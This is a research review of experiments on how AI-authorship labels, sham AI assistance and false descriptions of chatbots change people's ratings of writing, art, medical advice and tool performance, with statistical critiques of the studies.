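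An early report from the same project, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), found less consistent effects. In one experiment, the label had no significant effect among 1,383 people who read factual or fictional stories about subjects such as the moon landing. In a second, with 1,342 people, the AI label lowered ratings of poems by 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations, mainly for poems in the first person. Raj, Berg and Seamans suggested that people object to AI authorship when the writing conveys a distinctly human experience. The later experiments did not support this, because neither first-person prose nor stories about human characters consistently received a larger penalty. The final analysis left out the experiment with factual stories because the others were all about creative writing, but including it gave similar results.

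Todasco and Cesare found no reliable penalty for naming an AI as the author. On a seven-point scale, readers gave the stories an average of 4.72 with J. Taylor's name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no author named. None of these differences was statistically significant. A simple dislike of AI also would not explain why the stories with no named author scored lowest.

This result is consistent with the larger study. The gap between the human and AI labels is about 0.14 standard deviations. With around 80 readers in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly a 0.17 advantage for the AI label to a 0.45 penalty, which includes 0.24. The experiment would have needed about 270 readers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24.

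### Visual art

De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined the results of earlier experiments and grouped them by what viewers judged.

| What viewers judged | Examples | Studies | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic visual qualities | Colour, shape | 6 | Small |
| Feelings and value | Beauty, liking, awe | 27 | Small |
| Meaning | Creativity, profundity, skill | 26 | Moderate |

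If a small effect is 0.2 standard deviations and a moderate one is 0.5, as is conventional, the same label can lower a picture's rating more than twice as much when the survey asks how creative the picture is instead of how much the viewer likes it. Creativity and skill are partly qualities of the maker, so learning who or what made the picture is relevant to judging them. It is harder to see why this should affect ratings of the colours, but only six studies asked about basic visual qualities. Judgements of creativity and liking may also be connected. *Defending humankind*, which reports four experiments with 1,708 people, argues that viewers like art less under an AI label because they find it less creative and then feel less awe.

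The penalty varied a lot between studies. *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that it was larger among older people, and larger in online experiments than in laboratories and galleries. In the same article, De Rooij warns that many experiments presented AI as an artist working alone, when artists generally use it as a tool. Those experiments may have provoked a stronger reaction than an accurate description of most AI art would.

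### Medical and personal advice

Most people want something closer to advice than to poetry from an AI system. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people scenarios in which patients received medical advice. Everyone read the same advice, but the researchers attributed it to a human physician, an AI or both together.

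In the first of their two studies, Reis and colleagues found that people rated advice labelled as a physician's 0.27 standard deviations higher for empathy and 0.28 higher for reliability than advice labelled as an AI's. Labelling the advice as coming from both an AI and a physician didn't raise the ratings above those for AI alone. The second study found the same pattern, and people were also less willing to follow the advice when they believed AI was involved.

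The label had no effect on how comprehensible people found the advice, though someone who simply wanted to express disapproval of AI could have marked it down for that too. Readers can tell whether they understand a text, but they can't easily check whether medical advice is reliable, so they have more reason to consider its source when judging reliability.

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), people again found advice more credible when they thought it came from a nurse, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered considerably more. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026) reports that some experiments found a loss of trust in physicians who use AI and others found none.

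In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a physician. The average score for competence was 3.85 when AI wasn't mentioned and 3.58 when the physician was said to use it for treatment. Using AI for administration also lowered the score, to 3.71, although paperwork has little to do with medical competence.

In Festor and colleagues' second crossed experiment, the AI label lowered overall ratings of relationship advice by 0.26 standard deviations, while GPT-4's advice scored 0.53 higher than human advice. The actual source mattered about twice as much as the label. The researchers had chosen the most human-sounding texts from each source, so the comparison may not hold for typical chatbot prose.

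Festor and colleagues also asked about three kinds of empathy. The AI label lowered ratings of whether the author seemed to have experienced similar emotions, from 3.41 to 3.08 on a five-point scale. The label had no significant effect, by the study's strict threshold, on ratings of whether the author seemed to recognise the other person's feelings or want to help. Someone who thinks AI has no emotions should give a lower rating for shared emotions however good the text is, so a lower rating there isn't necessarily a mistake about the advice.

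*Beyond the Assigned Label* (Ebrahimi, Weisker and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary use by having 187 people talk to a mental health chatbot, which was labelled as AI for some and as human for others. The label made no significant difference to satisfaction, perceived empathy or how much people felt the session had helped. But the researchers did not check whether participants believed the label, and some people given the human label may have guessed the truth. With about 93 people per label, the experiment also had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than most of the penalties in studies of advice.

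### What changes the size of the penalty

There is only weak evidence that people object more to AI in emotional writing than in factual writing. The null result for stories about the moon landing covered both fiction and fact, and Raj and colleagues found no consistent difference between emotional and neutral stories. The quality being rated seems to matter more. Penalties tend to be larger for creativity, empathy and reliability, which depend partly on who made the work, than for clarity, which readers can judge from the text alone.

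**Prior attitudes** also affect ratings, and they can make an average misleading. Todasco and Cesare asked readers how positive they were about AI and how likely they were to recommend the story. Readers one standard deviation more positive about AI gave recommendations 1.17 points higher when the story was labelled as Claude's, but only 0.39 points higher when it was labelled as J. Taylor's. The 0.39 may just be generosity, since those readers thought a human had written the story. The remaining 0.78 is a difference in how people responded to the label.

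On these figures, a reader one standard deviation more negative than average would score the AI-labelled stories about 1.1 points below the human-labelled ones. Readers one standard deviation more positive than average showed no penalty. An average effect near zero can therefore include a large penalty from some people.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that people who were more accepting of AI beforehand reported more empathy and more benefit from the session, and that the link with empathy depended on the label. Neither team assigned attitudes at random, so these are only correlations. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) found that disclosing AI help with writing often made ratings of the same text vary more between people. People who were confident in their own writing were more likely to lower their ratings.

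**Inferred effort** is another possible explanation. Todasco and Cesare's readers thought a story took 148 minutes to write if it was credited to J. Taylor, 75 minutes if no author was named and 6 minutes if it was credited to Claude. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few huge guesses.) The 75-minute estimate suggests that many readers assumed a human had written the unlabelled stories.

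Readers who thought a story had taken longer to write also enjoyed it more, with a correlation of 0.29. But if perceived effort caused enjoyment, the AI label should have noticeably reduced enjoyment, because it greatly reduced perceived effort. For one story, the researchers' model implied that this would cut enjoyment by about one point, yet readers enjoyed the story about equally under either label. The model fits this result only if the AI label also increased enjoyment in some other way, cancelling the loss. A simpler explanation is that readers who enjoyed a story assumed its author had worked hard on it.

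Perceived effort may affect opinions of the author more than opinions of the work. McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* found no reliable difference in how people rated work by a human with an AI and work by two humans. But people thought the creators who had used AI had put in less effort, and judged them more harshly.

**Seeing a mix of human and AI work** may also increase the penalty. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read identical, human-written profiles of Airbnb hosts. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only if people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles, which the researchers who ran the experiment called the *Replicant Effect*. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) argues that online bookshops are such a mixed setting, because readers might suspect any book.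 But a mixture can't be necessary for every penalty, since Raj and colleagues' participants each read only one text.

Direct comparisons produced some of the largest shifts. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) collected 16,200 choices between a human text and an AI text that did the same job. Some people saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped labels.

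| Share choosing the human text | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia paragraphs | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Without labels, people slightly preferred the AI texts in all three tasks. With true labels, they clearly preferred the human ones. Swapping the true labels changed preferences most for news summaries, by 37 percentage points, which is more evidence that labels also affect how people judge factual content.

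The shifts were this large partly because people had to choose. If two summaries seem equally good, even a slight preference for human work can decide the choice, whereas someone rating them separately could give both the same score. Seeing both labels together may also have made it obvious what the researchers were studying.

### When people guess the source

Outside experiments, people often see no label and have to decide for themselves whether a human or an AI made something. *Beauty Is Human* analyses an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was by a human or an AI. The typical participant got 60% right. When asked for their favourite picture, 9,152 participants named one they had judged.

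Participants thought their favourite picture was by a human 76.6% of the time, while other participants thought this about the same pictures 54.6% of the time. After adjusting for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone, the difference was 22.1 percentage points. The difference was almost the same whether the favourite was by a human or by AI, so people recognising good human art can't fully explain it.

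Among people with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47% picked an AI picture as their favourite. Of those who did, 80% believed a human had made it.

People may have credited humans with the pictures they liked because believing that a human made a picture makes it more enjoyable. This would explain why the difference was larger among people most negative about AI art (24.8 points) than among the most positive (16.6). The poetry experiment that the same paper reanalyses also offers some support. Telling people that a named poet, not an AI program, had written the poems raised ratings by 0.81 points on a seven-point scale, close to the 0.89-point gap between poems that unlabelled readers took for human work and for AI work. But the poets included Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, so their fame may account for some of the 0.81-point increase.

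The poetry results also fit the opposite explanation, that liking comes first. Readers rated each poem before guessing its source, and a "human" guess was 11.5 percentage points more likely with each extra rating point. They also liked the AI poems more than the human ones and guessed "human" more often for the AI poems. People who mentioned qualities such as beauty or soul when explaining their guesses about the pictures usually guessed "human", although fewer than 2% of explanations did so. The order of the questions doesn't show which came first, because a reader can suspect AI from the first line and give a low rating before being asked about the source.

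Other explanations are possible. A picture that seems intentional may be both more likeable and more human-looking, or people may just want their answers to be consistent. Familiarity with famous paintings is a poor explanation, because the difference was just as large among people who had seen none of the pictures before.

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians also did about as well as chance at guessing whether psychological advice came from an expert or an AI, but they rated advice higher when they thought it came from an expert.

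Experiments with random labels show that belief can change ratings, so belief probably causes at least some of the difference in liking. Liking may well affect belief too, but neither the picture test nor the poetry experiment varied liking at random to test this. If both happen, the ratings gap between work people believe is human and work they believe is AI will overstate the effect of belief.

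### How large the penalty is likely to be

The ranges below are rough judgements based on these studies, for people who rate one output at a time. A penalty of zero means the AI label makes no difference to the rating.

| Content and question | Plausible penalty, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Factual prose: quality and enjoyment | 0 to 0.2 |
| Poems and fiction: quality and enjoyment | 0.1 to 0.3 |
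| Visual art: beauty and liking | Around 0.2 |
| Visual art: creativity and meaning | Around 0.5 |
| Medical advice: empathy and reliability | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Medical advice: clarity | Around 0 |
| Relationship advice: overall satisfaction | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Conversation with a mental health chatbot: satisfaction | Unclear, possibly 0 |

The range for factual prose depends mostly on one experiment from early 2023. The ranges for visual art may be too high for galleries and younger viewers. The evidence is weakest for live conversations, which most resemble what satisfaction surveys measure.

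Ratings on a five-point scale often have a standard deviation of about one, so a typical penalty for advice would be between 0.1 and 0.4 points. That is enough to give the better of two similar sources the lower rating, as happened with Zhu and colleagues' texts.

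## AI assistance that does nothing

People in attribution experiments judge finished work, but most ratings of AI systems come from people who have used them. To study users, researchers can give everyone the same task and tell some of them that an AI is helping, when it is a sham. Since nobody gets any real help, a difference between the groups in how well people did, or thought they did, has to come from what the researchers told them.

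Sham AI assistance serves the same purpose as SAMSON's placebo tablets, and it allows two kinds of experiment. Kosch and colleagues call a comparison between a sham and no assistance a *placebo study*, and a comparison between a working system and a sham a *placebo-controlled study*. As in medicine, the first measures the effect of the description, and the second measures what the system adds beyond that. An ordinary user test compares the real system with no assistance, so both effects are counted as the system's. Kosch and colleagues searched the ACM Digital Library, a large collection of computing research, and found 27 relevant publications that dealt with placebos, only four of which had compared a working system with a sham.

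Users can believe in sham AI assistance only if they can't see the output it is supposed to produce. Researchers can pretend that an AI is choosing puzzles of the right difficulty, but nobody would believe that a chatbot was working if it wrote nothing. Sham-AI experiments therefore study background assistance, and researchers who study chatbots have to give users a working model and describe it falsely.

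### Word puzzles

Kosch and colleagues asked people to unscramble words, with 45 seconds for each. In their first experiment, everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order. One group heard that it would get no assistance. A second heard that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. A third heard that an AI would read their heart rate and emotions through the webcam and adjust the difficulty accordingly. Of 369 participants, 255 remained after the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the instructions or made little effort.

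Before starting, participants rated how well they would do compared with the other groups, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). They rated their performance again at the end. People who thought the puzzles were responding to their mistakes gave higher ratings than the group without assistance both times. The webcam group's ratings did not differ significantly from the unassisted group's at either point. Accuracy was 70.6% without assistance, 71.1% with the supposed response to mistakes and 67.6% with the supposed webcam AI, and these differences were not significant either.

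The analysis of the second experiment included 75 of the 100 people recruited. Each attempted 40 puzzles with the webcam AI supposedly on and 40 without it. This time the webcam story worked, and people rated their performance higher with the AI (4.31) than without it (2.93), combining ratings from before and after use. They solved about 24 puzzles each time, close to the 24.4 they had expected with the AI but more than the 21.1 they had expected without it.

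Doing the task both with and without the supposed AI may have made the AI more noticeable, just as seeing human and AI texts side by side produced some of the largest label effects. But the second experiment also had more puzzles and a pretend calibration of the AI, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of doing the task both ways.

People who expected the AI to help them more also did better with it, relative to their own score without it (a correlation of 0.28). Kosch and colleagues take this as partial support for a placebo effect on performance. However, they asked participants what they expected before each round, and half of the participants did the AI round second. Someone who had become better at the puzzles by then could both expect more and solve more, whatever they believed about the AI.

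### A letter task and the drift-diffusion model

In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) used a simpler task and also tried to create negative expectations. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second before a scribble replaced it, then pressed a key to indicate which of two similar letters, such as E and F, they had seen. Each of the 64 people in the final sample did 200 trials with a sham AI "active" and 200 with it "inactive". The AI supposedly adjusted the pace to their stress, measured through electrodes on two fingers. About half heard that the AI had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress, and the rest heard that it had done the reverse.

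Both groups expected the AI to help. Participants estimated their scores before and after the task, and these estimates averaged 142 of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it. The positive and negative descriptions made no reliable difference to the estimates.

Performance changed slightly, unlike in the word puzzles. Average response time was 604 milliseconds with the AI supposedly active and 611 without it, and accuracy was 90.1% against 89.4%. Aalto University's title, *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, overstates a gain of about 1% in speed. Practice alone made participants 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first.

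People can respond faster by taking less care, so Kloft and colleagues also fitted a *drift-diffusion model*, which uses speed and accuracy together. In this model, a person collects noisy evidence until there is enough of it for one answer or the other. The *drift rate* (ν) is how quickly the evidence builds up. The *boundary separation* (α) is how much evidence the person requires, so a cautious person has a larger α. The *non-decision time* (τ) covers everything else, such as seeing the letter and moving a finger. In the simplest version, where neither answer has a head start, the share of correct answers P and the average response time are:

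P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−αν))

Average response time = τ + (α ÷ 2ν) × (2P − 1)

For example, with α = 1.3, ν = 1.7 and τ = 0.3 seconds, a person gets 90.1% right and takes an average of 607 milliseconds to respond. Raising either the drift rate or the boundary separation by 5% increases accuracy to 91.1%. But the higher drift rate cuts the average response time to 599 milliseconds, while the wider boundaries lengthen it to 630. Researchers can therefore use the model to tell whether someone is taking in the letters better or just being more careful.

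When participants thought the AI was active, they gathered evidence faster (a higher drift rate) and waited for slightly more of it before deciding (wider boundaries). Their non-decision time was also shorter. Kloft and colleagues had predicted that a positive description would make people less cautious, but participants were slightly more cautious.

Belief in the AI's help may not have caused any of this. Ten participants said afterwards that they had not believed in the AI, and 27 said they had been partly suspicious, yet the effect on speed did not depend on their stated belief. Kloft and colleagues asked only after revealing the deception, so some people may have claimed doubts they never had. But just before the "active" trials, participants had also read that the AI would monitor their behaviour and bodily signals. Feeling watched could have made them concentrate harder even if they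 thought the AI was useless.

### A computer mouse with supposed AI

Some companies sell "AI-assisted" computer mice whose only AI feature is a button that opens a chatbot. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) tested how such claims affect users. They had 28 students use the same ordinary office mouse in three conditions. In the first, it was just a mouse. In the second, an AI supposedly predicted the pointer's path and corrected jerky movements. In the third, an AI supposedly used heart rate, blood oxygen and sweat readings from a sensor under the left hand. The researchers also staged a small connection error to make the AI more convincing.

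Students clicked back and forth between two targets. Fitts's law, a well-tested model of pointing, defines the difficulty of each movement in bits as log₂(2D ÷ W), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. Doubling the distance or halving the width adds one bit. *Throughput* is difficulty divided by movement time, with the width adjusted for how much a person's clicks scatter, so it increases with both speed and accuracy.

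| | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance, 1 to 7 | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Workload after use, 0 to 100 | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Usability after use, 0 to 100 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |
| Throughput, bits per second | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

Both AI claims raised expectations by about two points, but nothing measured during or after use differed reliably. The closest to an exception was the usability score for the biosensor, which was ten points lower. The three usability scores differed significantly in one statistical test, but the data did not meet that test's assumptions, and the difference was not significant in a test that did not require them.

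If the drop is real, the sensor itself seems a likelier cause than disappointment. The biosensor claim was the most elaborate and so the easiest to fall short of, but students expected just as much from the predictive AI, and its usability score hardly fell. Students had to rest their left hand on the sensor, and one complained of having to concentrate on that hand. This would be inconvenient whatever they believed about the AI, so the biosensor condition doesn't isolate belief as well as the predictive AI condition does.

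A sample of 28 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. Most of the label penalties for writing and advice are smaller than that, so a sample this size could miss them. The usability scores for the ordinary mouse and the predictive AI were only half a point apart. But if each person's two scores correlated at 0.5, as the researchers assumed when choosing the sample size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about seven points worse with the AI to six points better. Detecting a change as small as the one in Kloft and colleagues' response times would take around 550 people.

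In interviews, most students said they had noticed the AI's support. They described the pointer as "smoother" or "faster" with the predictive AI, and one liked not having to move their hand so far. Nobody suspected a deception, although some wondered whether they had just improved with practice. If a company had asked customers whether this mouse's AI feature helped, it would probably have received good ratings.

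### Why the results differ

The questions these studies asked probably explain much of what they found. Kosch and colleagues define the placebo effect as a belief in improvement that lasts after use, and they measured it by asking people before and after to compare their performance with the other groups'. But in the first experiment, participants never saw how the other groups did, so when they made the comparison again at the end, they had little to go on except what they had believed at the start. Kloft and colleagues also repeated their expectation questions in the past tense. Von Felten and colleagues did not, and on their workload questionnaire, students rated their performance about the same in all three conditions.

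Even asking people both before and after they use a system doesn't always show that their belief in it lasted. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) analysed 27 people who played a card game while wearing a cap of electrodes that supposedly used AI and inaudible sounds to sharpen their thinking. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' agreement that they would do better with the system averaged 4.81 before the game, and their agreement that they had done better averaged 4.44 afterwards. The researchers concluded that the belief had lasted, but they compared these averages with 3, and the midpoint of the scale is 4. Only the first average is significantly higher than 4.

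All four teams measured workload with an established questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, and none found a reliable effect. However, *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games* (Denisova and Cairns, 2015) found that sham AI raised scores on a validated questionnaire about immersion, the feeling of being absorbed in a game, so its effects are not limited to questions that researchers wrote themselves. Denisova and Cairns told some players that a survival game had an AI that adapted to them, but the game placed objects and monsters at random. Among 21 people who played both ways, immersion averaged 119.9 with the supposed AI and 111.9 without it. Among 40 people who played only one way, the averages were 124.2 and 116.0, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations.

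A random game world gives players much more to interpret than a row of targets. One player thought spiders had changed tactics in response to the player's actions the night before. Denisova and Cairns (2019) point out that players may be unable to tell from experience whether a complex adaptation is present, so nothing in the game can disprove the claim that it adapts. People know how a mouse normally feels, so they may be better at noticing that nothing has changed, but participants still expected more of the mouse before using it.

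The word puzzle results fit this explanation less well. People could check whether a mistake led to an easier puzzle, but not what an AI saw through the webcam. Yet in the first experiment, only the claim they could check raised ratings. The obvious test would be to use the same sham on a familiar and an unfamiliar task, but none of these experiments did that.

There is less evidence about satisfaction than about self-judged performance. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which settings for a social media feed made users more satisfied even though the settings did nothing. Von Felten and colleagues say that neither their own study nor a 2025 study of similar settings found such an effect.

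### Negative descriptions and the nocebo effect

To show a nocebo effect of AI assistance, researchers would have to make people expect harm from an AI and then find that they did or felt worse. Kosch and colleagues left this to future work. Kloft and colleagues tried it, but their participants expected help even after reading that the system had made earlier users perform worse, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a negative expectation.

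They then gave the negative description to 90 people online, who only had to predict their performance. 46 of them had to answer questions about the description correctly before they could continue.

| Expected with the AI | Not required to answer correctly | Required to answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Better overall (4 is neutral) | 5.11 | 4.59 |
| Faster (50 is neutral) | 70.1 | 60.7 |
| Extra correct answers out of 200 | 20.2 | 2.7 |

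Making sure people understood the description lowered their expectations, but they still expected to be faster and do better overall. Only their expected number of correct answers became roughly neutral. When participants explained their predictions about overall performance, 41 of the 90 mentioned trust in AI or the help it would give, and only four expected it to get in the way. One wrote that AI models improve people's performance, so this one surely would too.

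Kloft and colleagues argue that a wish to please the researchers can't explain these results, because people who had read the negative description should have reported that the AI made them worse. But at the start of that description, participants read that people work better when difficulty matches their stress, and that "our team" had developed the AI for this reason. They could easily have concluded that the researchers hoped it would work, and they had just read a plausible reason why it should. The negative description was therefore a fairly weak test of whether people will believe an AI is harmful.

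A nocebo effect from a negative description of AI assistance therefore remains unproven, but there is some evidence of one for other technology. Kloft and colleagues describe an experiment on shooting games in which false information about *latency*, the delay between a player's action and the game's response, made people play worse and enjoy the game less. People may more readily believe that a delay will hurt them than that an assistant will.

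## Working models described as better or worse than they are

Unlike users of a sham AI, users of a working chatbot see output that could contradict what researchers told them. A false description can therefore raise or lower their ratings. Someone who reads that a weak model is excellent may keep believing it, or may feel let down and rate the model lower.

### Assimilation and contrast

High expectations can raise a rating through *assimilation*, in which people rate a system closer to what they expected, or lower it through *contrast*, in which they judge the system by how far it exceeds or falls short of what they expected. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) cite evidence for both in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. People rated an interactive system higher if they saw a good review before using it, and lower if they saw a bad one. But users who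 discovered hidden jokes in voice assistants such as Alexa came to expect more of them, and were disappointed when they reached the assistants' limits.

A simple formula covers both processes:

S = aE + b(P − E)

S is the satisfaction rating, E is what the user expected, and P is the performance the user perceived, so P − E is the disconfirmation. The strength of assimilation is a, and the strength of contrast is b. The formula can also be written as S = (a − b)E + bP. Raising expectations by one point therefore changes the rating by a − b, which raises the rating only if a is greater than b.

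Suppose users think a system performs at 4 out of 5, and a is 1.

| | Users expected 3 | Users expected 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak contrast (b = 0.6) | 3 + 0.6 = 3.6 | 5 − 0.6 = 4.4 |
| Strong contrast (b = 1.4) | 3 + 1.4 = 4.4 | 5 − 1.4 = 3.6 |

Advertising that raises expectations from 3 to 5 increases the rating by 0.8 points if contrast is weak and lowers it by 0.8 points if contrast is strong. If a and b are equal, the advertising doesn't change the rating, even though both processes may be strong.

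The calculation assumes that perceived performance, P, stays the same, but people who expect good answers may read them more charitably. If each extra point of expectation raises P by k points, the rating changes by a − b + bk. With a = 1 and b = 1.4, an extra point of expectation lowers the rating by 0.4 points when k is 0 but raises it by 0.3 when k is 0.5. An experiment that varies only the description measures this total effect and can't separate its parts.

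The formula is a simple version of Oliver's theory of disconfirmation, which Anol Bhattacherjee adapted in 2001 to explain why people keep using information systems. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) explains that, in the adapted theory, disappointed users are also less willing to accept a system.

### Six models under true and false names

Morabito and colleagues tested the effects of false descriptions of working chatbots in a crossed design with 162 people in the United States. They used three models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4). In public rankings, each company's three models fell into a bottom, middle and top tier.

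Each participant used one model. Before using it, they saw a page about a model from the same family, which was either the one they were about to use, a better one or a worse one. The page gave the model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, and compared it with the rest of its family. Participants had to answer three questions about the page correctly before they could continue.

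Participants then did three tasks with the chatbot, spending at least five minutes on each. They tried to reproduce a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job and made up funny acronyms from sets of letters. The best entry in each task won $10. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5 using a rubric. Participants also rated the chatbot before and after the tasks.

| Average rating before use | Oversold | Accurately described | Undersold |
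|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use, 1 to 5 | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |

Ratings from the oversold and undersold groups differed by a statistically significant 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and ease, and 0.66 for intelligence, also statistically significant. Most of the gap in intelligence ratings came from underselling. The oversold group's ratings did not differ significantly on either measure from those of the group given an accurate description.

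The paper describes the first questionnaires as coming before the description page, in which case the description couldn't have caused these gaps. The stated order is probably a mistake, because the rest of the paper treats the ratings as a response to the description. If the description had no effect, a gap in intelligence ratings this large would appear in only about one in a thousand experiments.

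After the tasks, ratings had risen in the group told the model was worse than it was, fallen in the group told it was better, and fallen slightly in the group given an accurate description. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap narrowed but did not close.

### How much of the gap remained

This conclusion depends on the ratings after use, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports the three groups' averages for those ratings or tests whether they differ. The appendix tests only the ratings before use, and its before-and-after chart combines all the groups. Another chart shows how much each group's average changed, but not whether the remaining gap is larger than chance would produce. The experiment was also small for this purpose. If use halved both gaps, a comparison of two groups of 54 would detect what remained only about 20% of the time for usefulness and ease, and 40% for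 intelligence.

The oversold and undersold groups also used different models.

| Model used | Described as bottom tier | Described as middle tier | Described as top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom tier | Accurate | Oversold | Oversold |
| Middle tier | Undersold | Accurate | Oversold |
| Top tier | Undersold | Undersold | Accurate |

Two-thirds of the oversold group used a bottom-tier model and none used a top-tier one, while the undersold group had the reverse. Suppose that, after use, each step up in the described tier adds d points to a rating and each step up in the actual tier adds m points. On average, the oversold group read descriptions four-thirds of a tier higher than the undersold group did, and used models four-thirds of a tier lower. The gap between them is therefore:

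Gap after use = (4 ÷ 3) × (d − m)

If d is 0.3 and people can't tell the models apart (m = 0), the gap is 0.4 points. If m is also 0.3, the gap is zero. So the gap could have narrowed because better models impressed the undersold group, even if the description had as much influence as before. A gap that remained would be stronger evidence of the description's influence than its size suggests, because the description would have to matter more than the model.

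The paper doesn't report a cleaner comparison, between the final ratings of the 54 people who read a top-tier description and those of the 54 who read a bottom-tier one. Both groups used the same mix of models, so the difference would be an effect of the description. The closest analysis relates each person's change in rating to the distance between the described and actual tiers, with the actual tier held constant. Ratings rose more when the description was lower, which suggests that the description lost some influence during use but doesn't show how much remained.

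Three short tasks were unlikely to remove the gap completely. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. They compared people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. People revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as the rule requires. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next, even though the AI's accuracy differed between tasks.

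Suppose one user expects 90% of a chatbot's answers to be right and another expects 50%, and each gives this expectation as much weight as ten answers they have seen. Both then see ten answers, six of them right. Under Bayes' rule, their beliefs become 75% and 55%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20. If they revise their beliefs only half as much as Bayes' rule implies, they end at 82.5% and 52.5%, and the gap is still 30 points. These are beliefs about accuracy, not satisfaction ratings, but ratings of usefulness and intelligence probably depend on these beliefs.

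### Whether the description changed the results

In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, people produced better work overall with better models, and the description of the model had no significant effect. The researchers say that quality depended only on the model's true capability, but their data do not rule out an effect of the description. Their best estimate is that a more flattering description helped about a third as much as a better model did, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a slight harm to a benefit almost as large as that of moving up a tier.

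People in the two groups also worked differently, mainly on the acronyms. Oversold participants sent more messages, but shorter ones, and the acronyms they submitted were closer to the chatbot's own wording. Morabito and colleagues attribute this to the description. But the oversold group mostly had the weakest models, and people may have to ask a weak model more times before it produces a good joke.

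### What predicted the change in ratings

Morabito and colleagues base the claim in their paper's title, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, largely on three possible predictors of how each person's ratings changed. They tested each predictor separately, so the figures below are ordinary correlations.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease | Change in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the results | −0.01 | 0.11 |
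| Change in confidence about doing the tasks with the chatbot | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Whether the chatbot met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Neither correlation with quality was statistically significant, while the other four clearly were. The paper concludes from this that experience affects people's ratings and output doesn't. But the measures could produce this pattern even if output did affect ratings.

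Change scores depend on people's first ratings. Someone who begins at 4.8 out of 5 can rise by only 0.2, and unusually high first ratings tend to be followed by lower ones because of regression to the mean. This can hide an effect of quality. Suppose enthusiasts give high first ratings and also produce better work, so that the quality of the work correlates at 0.2 with both the first and the final rating. If the two ratings are equally spread out, quality has no correlation with the change. But if the two ratings correlate at 0.5 with each other, then among people with the same first rating, those who produced better work still give slightly higher final ratings. Analysing final ratings with first ratings held constant would avoid this problem.

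GPT-5's quality scores were also noisy. Three people rated a sample of the results as a check. GPT-5's scores correlated with the average human score at 0.58 for the pictures, 0.17 for the messages and 0.16 for the acronyms, and at 0.30 overall. The human raters agreed with each other no better, so the noise may not be due to GPT-5, since people disagree about what is funny or persuasive.

Random error in a measure pulls its correlations towards zero:

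Observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If two human raters correlate at 0.30, the average of three has a reliability of (3 × 0.30) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.30) ≈ 0.56. The correlation between GPT-5's scores and true quality is then 0.30 ÷ √0.56 ≈ 0.40, which is the square root of those scores' reliability. So a true correlation of 0.3 between quality and the change in ratings would show up as about 0.12, close to the 0.11 the study found for intelligence.

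For usefulness and ease, the 95% confidence interval around −0.01 runs from about −0.16 to 0.14. After the same correction, the true correlation could be as high as 0.36. This calculation is rough, and averaging three tasks may have made the overall score more reliable than the separate ones. The scores were good enough to distinguish better models from worse ones, but they are so noisy that a weak correlation with them is poor evidence that people ignore quality.

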